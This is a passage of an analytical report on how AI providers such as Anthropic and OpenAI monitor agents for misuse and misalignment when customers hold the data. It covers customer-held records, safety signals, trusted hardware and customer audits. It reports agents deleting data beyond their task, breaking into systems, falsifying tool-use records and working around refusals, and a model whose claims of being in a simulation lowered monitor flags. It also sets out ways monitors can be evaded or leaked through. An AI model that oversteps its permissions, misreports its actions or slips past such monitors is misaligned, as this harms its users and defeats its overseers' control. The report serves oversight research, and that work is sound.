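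A provider can also combine some evidence without storing any text. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under ZDR. If an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden request, the provider could count the blocked attempts and restrict the account. This approach fails when each request looks innocent, because there are no flags to count. Anthropic had this difficulty with a user who bought goods for Russian government and defence customers. The price enquiries and supplier searches seemed "individually mundane". But the user's briefings to a director openly described a way around European trade controls, so a check on the right briefing might have caught the scheme.

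The covert platform for virus researchers shows the value and limits of checking single requests. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked every exchange about a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because it was worried by the content and the involvement of a military institute. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and that used a ZDR service to hide their requests. Anthropic learned how the platform's developers planned to redirect refused requests to a competitor's model because they also used Claude outside the ZDR service.

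One blocked request was enough to expose the platform, but Anthropic learned much of the rest from activity that ZDR did not cover. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The researchers continued to reach Claude through companies with ZDR. Anthropic could still block their most dangerous requests, but it could no longer follow their activity over time.

Anthropic concluded that it is "not sufficient" to analyse each interaction separately and then discard it. Yet it is giving eligible customers that arrangement on its Fable models until the new system is ready. The risk may be acceptable for a while if these customers are well-known banks and hospitals that are unlikely to misuse a model themselves, but a thief could still use a bank's API key, and the bank's agents are no less likely to be misaligned.

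## Can the provider's monitor read records that the customer holds?

The provider's monitor can read records that the customer holds if the customer gives the provider's software access to the stored text. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built a system that works this way. An automated monitor reads many of a customer's requests together, but the provider's staff receive only a safety signal, which is limited information about a flag without the text that triggered it. Both systems restore much of the cross-request detection that ZDR removes, but they leave human audit to the customer, and the provider needs the customer's consent to investigate an incident.

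### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026 and opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. Covered Models still require 30 days of records, but customers can now hold those records in their own cloud accounts. If the insurer used EFS for its coding agent, each request would go through these steps:

1. Anthropic's real-time classifiers check the request and Claude's answer, as they do for every customer.
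2. Anthropic sends an encrypted record of the exchange to storage that the insurer rents from Amazon or Google, then deletes its own temporary copy.
3. Automated scans read a rolling window of these records and look for patterns across requests.
4. If a scan finds a possible threat, the system creates a Safety Case. This lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but contains no prompts or outputs.
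5. The insurer's security team collects the Safety Case, reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.
6. Anthropic receives its own alert but cannot open the transcripts.

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, security teams can feed Safety Cases into the software they already use to collect alerts. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* mentions a deadline of seven calendar days for responding on Anthropic's own developer platform. An agent can do a lot of damage in seven days, so the insurer would need to stop the agent before reviewing the transcripts. The insurer may also need to preserve the records, because one that is already 24 days old when the flag arrives will otherwise be deleted at the 30-day limit, before the seven days are up.

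#### How much the scans read

In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's strongest models, describing the monitoring as "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. This could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not stated the length of the rolling window.

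The window's length matters because a monitor can combine only the evidence it reads together. In the earlier example of 20 suspicious questions, each question doubled the odds that the account was planning a break-in. If the attacker spread the questions evenly over 30 days, a seven-day window would contain about five of them. Those five would multiply the odds by 32, while all 20 would multiply them by about a million. With only five, the account would still look almost certainly innocent. A monitor could avoid this by carrying a running score from one window to the next, but Anthropic has not said whether its monitor does this.

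#### Records that the customer owns but cannot read

The stored records may include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and outputs, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic stores them in a sealed format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. The customer's key controls access to the records but does not necessarily let staff read them.

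Anthropic may have chosen this format to keep the model's raw reasoning confidential. Sealing could also make it harder for an intruder or a misaligned agent to alter a record unnoticed, but it complicates the review in step 5. Exame does not explain how a reviewer gets from a transcript's identifier to readable text. A company that keeps its own logs of the agent's sessions could perhaps match the identifier to them. Without such logs, it might hold a complete record of an incident that neither its staff nor Anthropic's could read.

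#### What EFS leaves out

A company can adopt customer storage, customer keys or fully automated review without adopting the others. Anthropic promised that none of them would change the model's behaviour, price or rate limits, but they do change which features work. Under EFS, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs and does not run Claude Managed Agents sessions. If the customer uses its own key, Covered Models also lose the feature that returns answers in a fixed format.

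EFS doesn't cover file uploads or code execution, though both still work, so the insurer could use features outside EFS as easily as it could use features outside the older form of ZDR. According to Abdullahi, EFS also excludes workspaces in Anthropic's HIPAA mode, so a hospital that relies on that mode for patient data would have to choose between the two.

Anthropic won't host agents for EFS customers, so these customers have to run them elsewhere, usually on their own machines. The stored records do not show everything that happens there.

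The term that lets Anthropic keep flagged sessions for up to two years also seems to conflict with EFS. Anthropic's developer documentation does not exempt EFS from the term, but Help Net Security reports that Anthropic keeps no copy after transferring the data. The two-year rule might apply only to text that a real-time classifier flags before the transfer. A bank that wants to be sure no Anthropic employee can read its flagged text should ask for that guarantee in its contract.

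#### When a cloud company runs the monitor

On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the whole data flow stays inside its environment. Amazon or Google therefore runs Anthropic's monitoring software on records in the customer's storage. Customers, particularly banks, wanted to avoid having another company handle their data, and this arrangement adds none. But it may further reduce what Anthropic learns. Turow told Metz that Anthropic would get an alert for each potential problem, but did not describe any difference between platforms. If Amazon received the alert and Anthropic did not, Amazon would know about a fault in Anthropic's model before Anthropic did.

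EFS does not yet protect every eligible customer. AWS is giving eligible Bedrock customers plain ZDR for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all their traffic with these models for up to 30 days for automated monitoring, and it plans to let EFS customers supply the storage and the keys. EFS support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

### Private Safety Processing

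OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. Like EFS, it needs stored text so that its monitor can compare related requests. OpenAI described two places to store it:

- **The customer's infrastructure.** OpenAI uses this option for ZDR.
- **OpenAI's infrastructure.** OpenAI encrypts the text with keys that the customer controls, and its staff have no copy of the keys. OpenAI was still developing this option in August.

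The choice could matter in court. In 2025, OpenAI had no ZDR content to preserve because it had stored none. With the second option, it would hold encrypted copies, and a judge could presumably order it to keep them. Reading them would still require the customer's key.

When the monitor detects a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI uses them to decide whether to take enforcement action, such as restricting the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text to appeal, explain legitimate work or help investigate abuse.

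Suppose the insurer's agent scans the insurer's own network, and the monitor reports the insurer for "unauthorised access, high severity". OpenAI might restrict the account without knowing that the insurer had asked for a security test. The insurer could then send the programmer's instruction and enough of the later transcript to show that the agent had followed it. Without that text, OpenAI would have to rely on the insurer's word.

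OpenAI began the rollout in September, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). In November OpenAI listed the system as half of a business package called Private Intelligence, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). The other half is private inference, which would hide text from OpenAI even while the model processes it.

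OpenAI also promised a technical white paper for September but does not appear to have published one by early December. Its announcement leaves out the length of the monitor's window, the list of categories and the enforcement rules. Anthropic has explained more about how its system works but has also left out the length of the window.

### The two systems compared

Scott DePasquale heads the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. He said that eight of the group's members had worked with Anthropic on who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. The table gives the answers for both systems.

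| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Customer's cloud account | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's |
| Keys | Customer | Customer |
| Who runs the monitor | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | OpenAI |
| Who reads flagged text | Customer's staff | Customer's staff; OpenAI's if the customer shares the text, or for suspected child abuse images |
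| What the provider learns | An alert with monitoring metadata, and the customer's report | Category and severity |
| Who can act | Customer, on the Safety Case; Anthropic, under its usage policy | Customer, on the full alert; OpenAI, on the signal |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems are very similar in who holds the data. The most important difference for AI control is that Anthropic expects customers to review each Safety Case and report their findings, whereas OpenAI has described no such duty. OpenAI may therefore hear mainly from customers who want a penalty reversed, and they have little reason to report that a flag was correct.

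### Finding patterns across requests

In the earlier example of ten attempts spread over many customers, the monitor caught 20% of what it could read. Its chance of catching at least one attempt was 46% under ZDR, compared with 89% if it could read everything. If customer-held records raised the readable share from 30% to 90%, that chance would rise to about 86% (1 − 0.82¹⁰).

The improvement is greater when all ten attempts happen at one company. At the insurer, the chance would rise from zero under plain ZDR to 89% under either new system. These figures assume that the window is long enough and that the monitor's mistakes are independent.

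Patterns that span several companies are harder to find, because each company's text is in a separate account under a separate key. Anthropic wants to correlate activity "across time and accounts", but it does not explain in its announcement whether the monitor may compare the insurer's text with a bank's. If the monitor may not do so, the provider has to look for these patterns in the alerts.

A provider can learn a lot by counting alerts, without reading any text. Suppose it normally receives 50 alerts a day for destructive actions across all its customers, and the number rises to 80 after it releases a new version of its model. If alerts arise independently, the daily count would typically vary by about 7 in either direction, so a rise of 30 would almost certainly not be due to chance. The provider could pause the new version, but it could not tell from the count whether the model had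 become more destructive or customers had started asking it to delete more old data. If the monitor did not flag the extra deletions, the count would not rise at all.

After correcting a monitor, engineers could also run the new version over the last 30 days of records in every customer's storage to find what the old version missed. The announcements of EFS and Private Safety Processing do not describe such searches, and customers might want to approve each one. Turow expects the storage to cost customers very little, so some could probably afford to keep records longer than 30 days. The extra records would help with attacks that take months to discover, but they would also increase what a thief or a court could obtain.

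### How little a safety signal contains

Suppose a provider's signals use eight categories of harm and four levels of severity. Each signal is then one of 8 × 4 = 32 possible messages, so it carries at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information, enough to answer five yes-or-no questions. By the usual estimate, English text carries about one bit per letter, so a signal carries roughly as much information as one English word.

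Most signals would carry even less, because some messages are far more common than others. If 90% of flags had the same category and severity, and the rest were spread evenly over the other 31 combinations, the average signal would carry just under 1 bit. The provider also knows which account raised the flag and when, so it knows whom to ask, but it can't determine what happened from this information.

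More categories would not solve the problem, because the signal records the monitor's classification of the text. If the monitor misclassifies a deletion, a more detailed label will contain the same error. An auditor can record whether the action was harmful in one bit, but somebody has to read the transcript to reach that verdict.

This limits what a provider can fairly do with a flag. In the earlier example, about 99 of the 100 flags left each day after a second automated check were false. If each flag came from a different customer and the provider suspended every flagged account, it would suspend about 77 innocent customers for each one with a real problem. The provider could wait for several flags from the same account, but an honest company that tests other companies' security would regularly trigger them too. The provider will usually have to ask the customer what happened.

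The victim of a misaligned agent will probably answer honestly, but in a misuse case the person answering might be the culprit or a colleague. A fraudulent company could report that it had reviewed the flag and found nothing wrong. The provider could not check this against the text, so it would have to either accept the explanation or close the account on evidence it had never seen.

A more informative signal would help the provider but reveal more about the customer. A one-sentence summary of the flagged action could settle many cases, but a summary from a law firm's account might also disclose a client's secret. As a compromise, the customer's reviewer could answer a few fixed questions, such as whether the user asked for the action, whether it caused harm and whether the agent tried to hide it. Three yes-or-no answers add at most 3 bits, but they could be more useful than the original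 5 because they come from someone who has read the transcript.

### Human audit by many separate teams

Under both systems, the customer's security staff do the human audit. Unlike a provider's auditors, they can ask the programmer whether the agent was supposed to delete the table. But the customer must find people to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security pointed out.

Dividing the work among companies also gives each team less experience with true flags. Suppose 100 companies of equal size shared the 100 daily flags in the example, of which 1.28 were true on average. A single team at the provider would see a true flag almost every day. The insurer's team would receive one flag a day and see a true one about once every 78 days. Even skilled and motivated staff would have few chances to learn what a misaligned action looks like, and after 77 false alarms they might not expect the next flag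 to be real.

The provider could reduce this problem by describing confirmed cases to all its customers, with the confidential details removed. For example, Anthropic could warn other companies that an agent had worked around a missing permission by using another program's password. Anthropic would depend on the first customer for a detailed report, since Anthropic's own alert would not contain the password or the command.

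### Correcting a monitor without seeing the text

A provider normally improves a monitor by reading the cases it got wrong. If customers read the flagged text instead, the provider must rely on their verdicts, which help with some corrections but not others.

Verdicts show how often each type of flag is wrong. In a 30-day month, the monitor in the example would produce 3,000 flags, about 38 of them true. If 1,500 of the flags were for destructive commands and customers confirmed only two, the provider would know that this part of the monitor was causing a lot of unnecessary work. It could raise the score needed for a flag, but might then miss the two real cases. To make the monitor better at recognising harmless deletions, its engineers would need to know what the other 1,498 commands were and why the users had wanted them.

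Verdicts also provide no information about attacks that the monitor missed. In the example, the two automated stages together miss an average of 0.72 harmful actions a day, or about 22 a month. Reviewers never see these actions because they aren't flagged. Searching at random would be impractical, since a person would have to read about 2.8 million unflagged actions to find one. The provider would hear about a missed attack only if the customer noticed the damage and reported it.

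Engineers have several partial substitutes for the missing text:

- **Text from elsewhere.** They can improve the monitor with sessions from the provider's own staff and from customers that allow retention. This works best for behaviour that looks the same everywhere, and less well for commands that are normal in one industry and alarming in another.
- **Staged attacks.** They can write transcripts of harmful behaviour and measure how many the monitor catches. The result applies only to the kinds of attack that they thought of.
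- **Examples that customers choose to share.** A customer could remove names and figures from a false alarm before sending it. But the details it removed might be the ones that confused the monitor.
- **Comparing two versions.** The provider could run an old and a new monitor over the same customer-held records. The system would return the number of flags from each, and the customer would read only the cases on which they disagreed.

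Anthropic's experience with the Mythos 5 break-in shows a limit of the last method. If the stored record kept the model's reasoning separate from its actions, a system that never showed anyone the text could have returned both of the monitor's flag rates, about 1% with the reasoning and about 50% without it. But Anthropic's staff probably thought to run the monitor without the reasoning because they could read the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. If they had seen only the 1% rate, they would have had no reason to think that anything was wrong.

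Corrections to the monitor also have to reach every place where it runs. A customer that lets a program read its confidential text is trusting that particular program, and each update changes the program. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates among the challenges of such systems. A known fault could remain for weeks if every bank insisted on testing a new monitor before allowing it. With automatic updates, customers would have to trust that no update would send more of their text to the provider.

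EFS is more likely to improve over time because of its reporting duty. The duty's value will depend on how many customers respond and how much they write. A report that only closes the case would let Anthropic adjust a threshold, while a few sentences on why the agent deleted the table might let Anthropic correct the monitor, or even the model.

### Investigating an incident

Customer-held records make an investigation possible in many cases where the provider would have no records under plain ZDR. If the insurer's table disappeared, 30 days of transcripts would exist outside the programmer's machine, where the agent would have more trouble altering them. Under EFS, the transcripts might include the model's reasoning, which is the most useful evidence of why the agent acted.

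The provider still needs the customer's help to use the records. Anthropic replayed transcripts with small changes and learned why its models had broken into real systems. To do the same for the insurer, the provider would need the full transcripts or permission to run the experiments inside the insurer's cloud account. A customer that had lost its own data would probably agree, but one whose agent had broken into a competitor's systems might refuse on its lawyers' advice, even though the provider would have the most to learn from that case.

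Tetali also names incidents and appeals as challenges for private monitoring. Companies could settle some of these in advance with a contract, which might require the customer to preserve flagged records immediately and, after a serious incident, to let the provider's investigators read them on the customer's premises. OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements describe sharing as voluntary or leave the response to the customer, so such a duty would have to come from a separate agreement or from law.

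### Do the monitors look for misaligned actions?

The signals Anthropic listed for EFS in September all concerned misuse, but by the November beta the monitor also checked for agents acting beyond their users' intentions. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database or an outside system.

OpenAI had included misalignment from the start, with its example of an agent that ignores an order to stop. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, reports that the company now monitors its frontier models across "most internal and external deployment settings". OpenAI made this change after the Hugging Face break-in in July. The announcement does not say how much of the external monitoring covers ZDR customers, or how much of it compares several of their requests.

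These examples are encouraging, but they are the easier cases. An agent that breaks into a database behaves much like a human intruder, so a monitor built to catch misuse might detect it. An agent that ignores an order to stop leaves a clear contradiction in the transcript. The insurer's agent did neither when it deleted the table, because it had permission to run the command. To catch the deletion, the monitor would have to determine that fixing a billing bug did not call for deleting customers' accounts. This is possible because stored transcripts contain the programmer's instruction, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not said how well their monitors compare an agent's actions with its instructions.

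The companies do not appear to have published detection rates or false alarm rates for either system. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS before the public beta, but no results seem to be public. Anthropic's published tests of its internal monitors are a poor substitute, because those monitors read its own staff's work and may differ from the software that scans customers' records.

With the provider's agreement, a customer could estimate the monitor's detection rate itself by staging harmless versions of misaligned actions in a test account. If it staged 20 and the monitor caught 14, the measured rate would be 70%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 88%. If 50 customers each ran 20 similar tests and pooled the results, the same 70% would be accurate to within about three percentage points. The provider could collect these results without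 seeing any confidential text, because the customers would have invented everything in the tests.

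## Can a monitor run on hardware the provider cannot look into?

A monitor can run out of the provider's view on the customer's own servers or in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that runs a program on data the machine's operator cannot read. A monitor on the customer's servers can have access to more of an agent's activity, but providers have reasons not to hand over their best monitors. A trusted execution environment can protect both the provider's monitor and the customer's text, but it does not make the monitor more accurate.

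### A monitor on the customer's own servers

Suppose the insurer runs its own monitor alongside its coding agent. The agent deletes a database table, and the database replies "OK". A monitor at the provider would have only the command and the reply, while the insurer could connect its monitor to many other records.

| Evidence | Provider's monitor | Insurer's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Command and reply | Yes | Yes |
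| What the command changed | Only what the reply mentions | Database logs, and the table before and after |
| Network connections | Only those that the agent's tools report | All traffic on the insurer's network |
| Reason for the work | Only what the programmer typed | Also work tickets and approvals |
| Agents from other providers | No | Yes, if the insurer connects them |
| Agents at other companies | Yes, where contracts and technology allow | No |

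The extra evidence helps most with actions that look ordinary. The insurer's monitor could check whether the table held live accounts and whether anyone had approved a change to it, then stop the command before it ran. It could also compare the agent's transcript with the database's log, which would expose false records of tool use like those METR found after the Hugging Face break-in. But it would have no information about similar faults at other companies unless those companies reported what their monitors flagged.

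Running the monitor locally does not by itself keep the text private. The monitor gathers text from departments that may not be allowed to read one another's files. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined software for running models locally. Such software answers faster when it reuses its work on the opening of an earlier prompt. The researchers could always tell from the response time whether the software had already processed a given opening, even over a long-distance network.

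#### What it costs

An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance calls running models on a company's own premises "prohibitively expensive", but it was introducing a competing approach. The cost depends mainly on the size of the monitor. Suppose the insurer's agents produce 100 million tokens (fragments of words) of new text a day. For each token, a model performs roughly two calculations per parameter, the parameters being the numbers that it learned in training. On chips that sustain 400 trillion calculations a second and have 80 gigabytes of memory each:

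- A monitor with 30 billion parameters would fit on one chip and read the day's text in about four hours.
- A monitor with a trillion parameters would need 13 chips just to hold it, at one byte per parameter, and they would be idle more than half the time.

Many companies can therefore afford a small monitor, but one as large as the largest models is expensive unless many customers share it. These figures assume that the monitor reads each piece of text once. If it reread the whole session at every step, a session of 200 equal steps would require about 100 times as much reading.

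### Why a provider may keep its best monitor

A provider's best monitor may be one of its most capable models, so giving a customer a copy would mean giving away a valuable product. A dishonest customer, or a thief, could also test the copy privately to learn what it misses. The copy might sit on servers that the monitored agent can reach.

A monitor may also leak information about its training data. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) studies whether an attacker can use a classifier's decisions to work out which private conversations its developer trained it on.

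Providers do release some smaller tools. OpenAI has published Privacy Filter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that finds personal details such as names, account numbers and passwords. The insurer could use it to mask these details in a transcript before sharing it with the provider, but the model does not detect misbehavior by an agent.

The insurer could instead build a monitor from an open-weight model, one that its developer has published for anyone to run. A monitor from another developer might also be less likely to share the agent's faults. But the insurer would have to write the monitor's instructions, set its alert threshold and test it, probably without having seen a confirmed case of misalignment.

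Sealed hardware can let a provider lend out a monitor without revealing it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, lists a similar use, in which a developer installs a model on a customer's premises without letting the customer read the model. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes work with the open-source project Tinfoil on running proprietary models with sensitive data. If a provider installed its monitor on sealed hardware at the insurer's premises, the insurer could give the monitor its database logs and network records without sending them to the provider.

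### How sealed hardware works

*OpenPcc* (2026) points out that on an ordinary server, the provider can read all the text that passes through, because it controls both the hardware and the software. A trusted execution environment limits that power with memory encryption, attestation and controls on the release of keys.

#### Memory encryption

The processor encrypts data before writing it to the machine's memory chips. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that the keys stay in protected parts of the processor that no software can read. An administrator with full control of the operating system would see only scrambled data, although they could still see the pattern of memory use.

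Large models run mostly on separate chips called accelerators, so the protection must cover them too. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, can do their own encryption and attestation. A system can also attach an ordinary accelerator to a sealed processor, but the data then travels between them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight". The largest models need many accelerators, and the connections between those accelerators also need protection.

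#### Attestation

Attestation is a signed proof of which program is running. As the environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The hardware signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with those of approved programs. It can also include a random number in its query to make sure the proof is new.

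The customer can leave this check to a specialist. According to its *Confidential Computing Primer*, the AI company Cohere uses Intel Trust Authority for its sealed service. Intel is independent of Cohere, but it also makes some of the processors that its service may have to verify.

#### Release of keys

A separate key service holds the keys that decrypt confidential data. The sealed program sends the service its attestation and a temporary public key. If the attestation matches an approved program, the service encrypts the data key with that public key, so only the sealed program can decrypt it. The provider can use this method to protect its monitor, and the customer can use it to protect stored transcripts.

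The protection is only as strong as the key service's rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an intruder who took over an administrator's cloud account could edit those rules and unlock the data without attacking the sealed hardware. The insurer should therefore make sure its agents cannot change the rules.

#### Speed

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need for sealed hardware, because it lets a program compute on data without decrypting it, but it is far too slow. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) simulated a simple classifier that used this method to label text as sensitive or not, and each request took about 5.15 seconds in total. The checks would add about 17 minutes to an agent session of 200 requests. The researchers also built software to check attestations, which added less than 0.1 seconds per request, or at most 20 seconds over the same session. The attestation times exclude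 any slowdown from running the model in sealed hardware, because the researchers did not build the full system.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compared the available methods and concluded that trusted execution environments are the only practical way to protect a language model while it runs. Gloria Z still expects customers to pay some "privacy premium", because most software for running models is designed more for speed than for verifiability.

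### One request through a sealed monitor

A system that combined these designs might handle the insurer's request as follows:

1. The programmer's software asks the sealed environment for an attestation and checks that it is running an approved model server and an approved monitor.
2. The software encrypts the programmer's instruction so that only the sealed program can read it. The provider's ordinary servers pass along the scrambled text.
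3. The sealed program decrypts the instruction, and the model writes a command to delete the table.
4. The monitor, in the same sealed environment or another one, reads the instruction and the command and scores how suspicious they are.
5. If the score is high enough, the program sends the provider a category and a severity. It sends the insurer a full alert, encrypted under the insurer's key.
6. The program returns the model's answer in encrypted form, or blocks it, and then erases its own copy of the text.

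The monitor would also need stored transcripts to compare this request with earlier ones. The insurer could keep the transcripts in its own cloud account and let its key service unlock them only for the approved monitor.

A safety signal creates another way for information to leave the sealed environment. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the sealed program may use the text only as strictly needed for inference (running the model to produce an answer), and it can communicate only through one predefined channel. If the provider added a safety signal, customers would need to check exactly what information it could carry.

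Even a very small signal can leak a lot if the program sends it often. If each signal carries about as much information as one English word, as in the earlier example, a dishonest monitor could send a 1,000-word text in 1,000 signals. A limit of ten signals a day would cap the leak at about ten words a day, but it would also prevent the provider from learning that an agent had raised hundreds of flags in an afternoon.

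### OpenAI's test of private inference

On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had begun testing private inference with a small group of business customers. The service would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even during processing. It uses isolated hardware whose security outsiders are supposed to be able to verify. OpenAI had first presented it at its developer conference on 29 September, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026).

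OpenAI calls this an alpha, or early, test. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, participating customers, release date or price, and that it was acquiring more hardware for a wider release. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge the service, and an attestation is of little use to a customer who cannot examine the program it identifies.

Apple, Google and Meta already run sealed inference systems, according to the forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* reports that Apple uses a similar approach for requests that Siri handles in the cloud. Large companies can therefore operate the technology, though a request to a phone's assistant is usually much simpler than a coding agent's session.

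Private inference would hide more from OpenAI than ZDR does, because ZDR still lets the company's automated systems read each request. If private inference works as described, any system outside the sealed environment would receive only encrypted text. That system could tell which account sent a request, when, and roughly how long the request was, but not whether the request was to fix a bug or to break into a network. Unless a monitor ran inside the sealed environment, the provider would lose its real-time checks as well as its stored records.

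OpenAI probably intends to run a monitor inside such hardware. It offers private inference in the same package as Private Safety Processing, and Tetali has argued that confidential computing can support strong safeguards. But OpenAI has not explained how private inference and Private Safety Processing work together.

Images of suspected child abuse pose a particular difficulty. OpenAI still reviews them manually under ZDR, so the sealed program would need a way to send them to OpenAI. Customers would then want proof that the program could not send anything else the same way.

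### What attestation cannot show

An attestation identifies a program but does not show how well it works. The monitor that flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during a real break-in could have passed every attestation check. But attestation can make test results more useful. If a provider published the detection rate of one version of its monitor, customers could use attestation to confirm that they were getting that version.

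The attestation also has to cover the monitor's settings. Gloria Z notes that when the security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's sealed system, it put heavy emphasis on gaps where something that affects the program's behaviour is missing from the hash. If the hash did not include a monitor's alert threshold, for example, somebody could set the threshold so high that the monitor never flagged anything, and the attestation would look the same.

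A complete attestation could prevent some real failures. If Anthropic's contractors had used software that required proof that the biological-weapons classifiers were on, the software would have blocked the connection on the first day of the eleven-month gap.

An approved monitor can also fail because the model server never calls it or because an intruder alters it after it starts. A safer design would release each answer only after the monitor had scored it. The operator can still shut down the whole environment, as Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges, and an agent that gained the operator's powers could do the same. The insurer's software should therefore stop the agent from acting whenever the monitor fails to respond. Sealing does prevent such an agent from reading the monitor's instructions, if the hardware works as intended.

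#### Updates

Any change to the sealed program changes its hash, so the customer's key service will not unlock data for the new version until the customer approves it. This delay is most dangerous when an update fixes a security flaw, because the old version is unsafe once the flaw becomes known.

The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggests a way to avoid most of these approvals. Its sealed program is a general-purpose loader that can run many models, so it needs few changes. Customers could examine its source code, build it themselves and check that the result matches the provider's version. The provider could then replace the monitor inside as often as it liked, and the loader would still limit what left the environment. Customers would know that a new monitor could not send out more text than the old one, but they would need test results to know whether it detected more.

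#### Hardware flaws

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protection of sealed hardware. Gloria Z describes Foreshadow, which extracted data from processors' protected memory, and Plundervolt, which changed a processor's voltage to cause errors that exposed its keys. Manufacturers can patch such flaws, but patches do little against somebody who can physically tamper with the machine, as a provider that owns the data centre can. Anyone who obtained a chip maker's signing keys could also forge an attestation for a program that never ran.

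These attacks are difficult, so the hardware would still protect the insurer from curious employees and ordinary thieves much better than a contract alone. It would be less reliable protection for an organisation whose secrets interest a foreign intelligence service.

An attestation also covers only one environment. As Gloria Z points out, the operator could start a second, unmonitored environment on the same machine. The insurer can protect its own traffic by refusing to connect to anything it has not approved. But a regulator who checked the insurer's environment could not conclude that the provider monitors all its customers.

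#### Checking the flags

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of how Private Safety Processing would handle false alarms. Sealed hardware makes a false alarm harder for the provider to correct, because its staff cannot read the text and the sealed program may already have erased it. The provider also has as many false alarms to check as it would if the same monitor ran on an ordinary server.

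A sealed program could do some of the investigation. After its table disappeared, the insurer could approve a program that replayed the stored transcript with small changes, as Anthropic did after its own break-ins, and reported only how often the model repeated the deletion. But someone would first have to read the transcript to decide which changes to try, and that person could be a provider employee only if the insurer gave permission.

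## Can customers do the auditing themselves?

Customers can judge many flagged actions better than a provider could, because they know what their agents were supposed to do. They are less able to recognise a misaligned model, because each company sees only its own few cases. A company may also prefer not to report an embarrassing case, but the provider needs reports from many companies to learn that its model is at fault.

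### What customers do well

If a monitor flags the insurer's agent for deleting a table, the insurer's reviewer can look up the work ticket, ask the programmer what the task was, and ask the database administrator whether the table mattered. A provider's auditor would have only the transcript. The insurer's staff can also lawfully read material that outsiders often cannot, such as medical claims or letters from the company's lawyers.

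Customers can also do more than providers to stop the damage. A provider can refuse the agent's next request, but that does not stop a script the agent has left running on the insurer's servers. The insurer can stop the script, cancel the agent's passwords and restore the table from a backup.

Many large companies already have insider-risk teams, which look for employees who steal data or sabotage systems. These teams know how to open a case quietly, preserve evidence and bring in lawyers. They would need much the same procedures to investigate an agent.

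Several customers that helped design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) made parts of this case in statements Anthropic published in September. FIS, which supplies software to financial institutions, said the system would send flags directly to its own security team. Stripe said its own security controls would govern how the logs are accessed and reviewed. Another customer said the safeguards put it in control.

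Anthropic chose which statements to publish, and Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic's feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers. The statements are mostly about who holds the data, and none explains how a reviewer would tell a misaligned action from an honest mistake. A global bank can probably assign people to learn this, but a company with two IT employees cannot.

### Recognising a misaligned action

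Insider-risk teams look for unusual behaviour, such as an employee working at three in the morning, copying thousands of files or opening another department's systems, but a coding agent may do all of this in its ordinary work. Reviewers of agents have to look for other signs, such as an agent working around a refusal, using a password meant for another task, or reporting success after a test has failed. According to Anthropic, companies want help extending their insider-risk monitoring to agents, which suggests that many do not feel ready.

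They will also get little practice. In the earlier example, the insurer's team received one flag a day, and only about five a year were true. The provider could help by mixing staged transcripts of misaligned actions into the queue. One for every 20 real flags would give the team about 18 more examples a year. The provider could also use the share that reviewers caught to judge how far to trust their verdicts. The insurer would have to help write these transcripts, because its reviewers would soon spot any that did not resemble its own work.

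### Why the provider needs many reports

Suppose 200 customers each run 5,000 sessions a month with the faulty model described earlier, which wrongly deletes a database table once in 100,000 sessions. Together they would lose about ten tables a month, but the insurer would lose only one every 20 months on average. If exactly ten tables disappeared in a month, there would be about an 80% chance that each belonged to a different company.

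If the provider starts investigating after the third similar report, the number of tables lost by then depends on how likely customers are to report a loss.

| Share of losses reported | Reports per month | Average time until the third report | Tables lost by then, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
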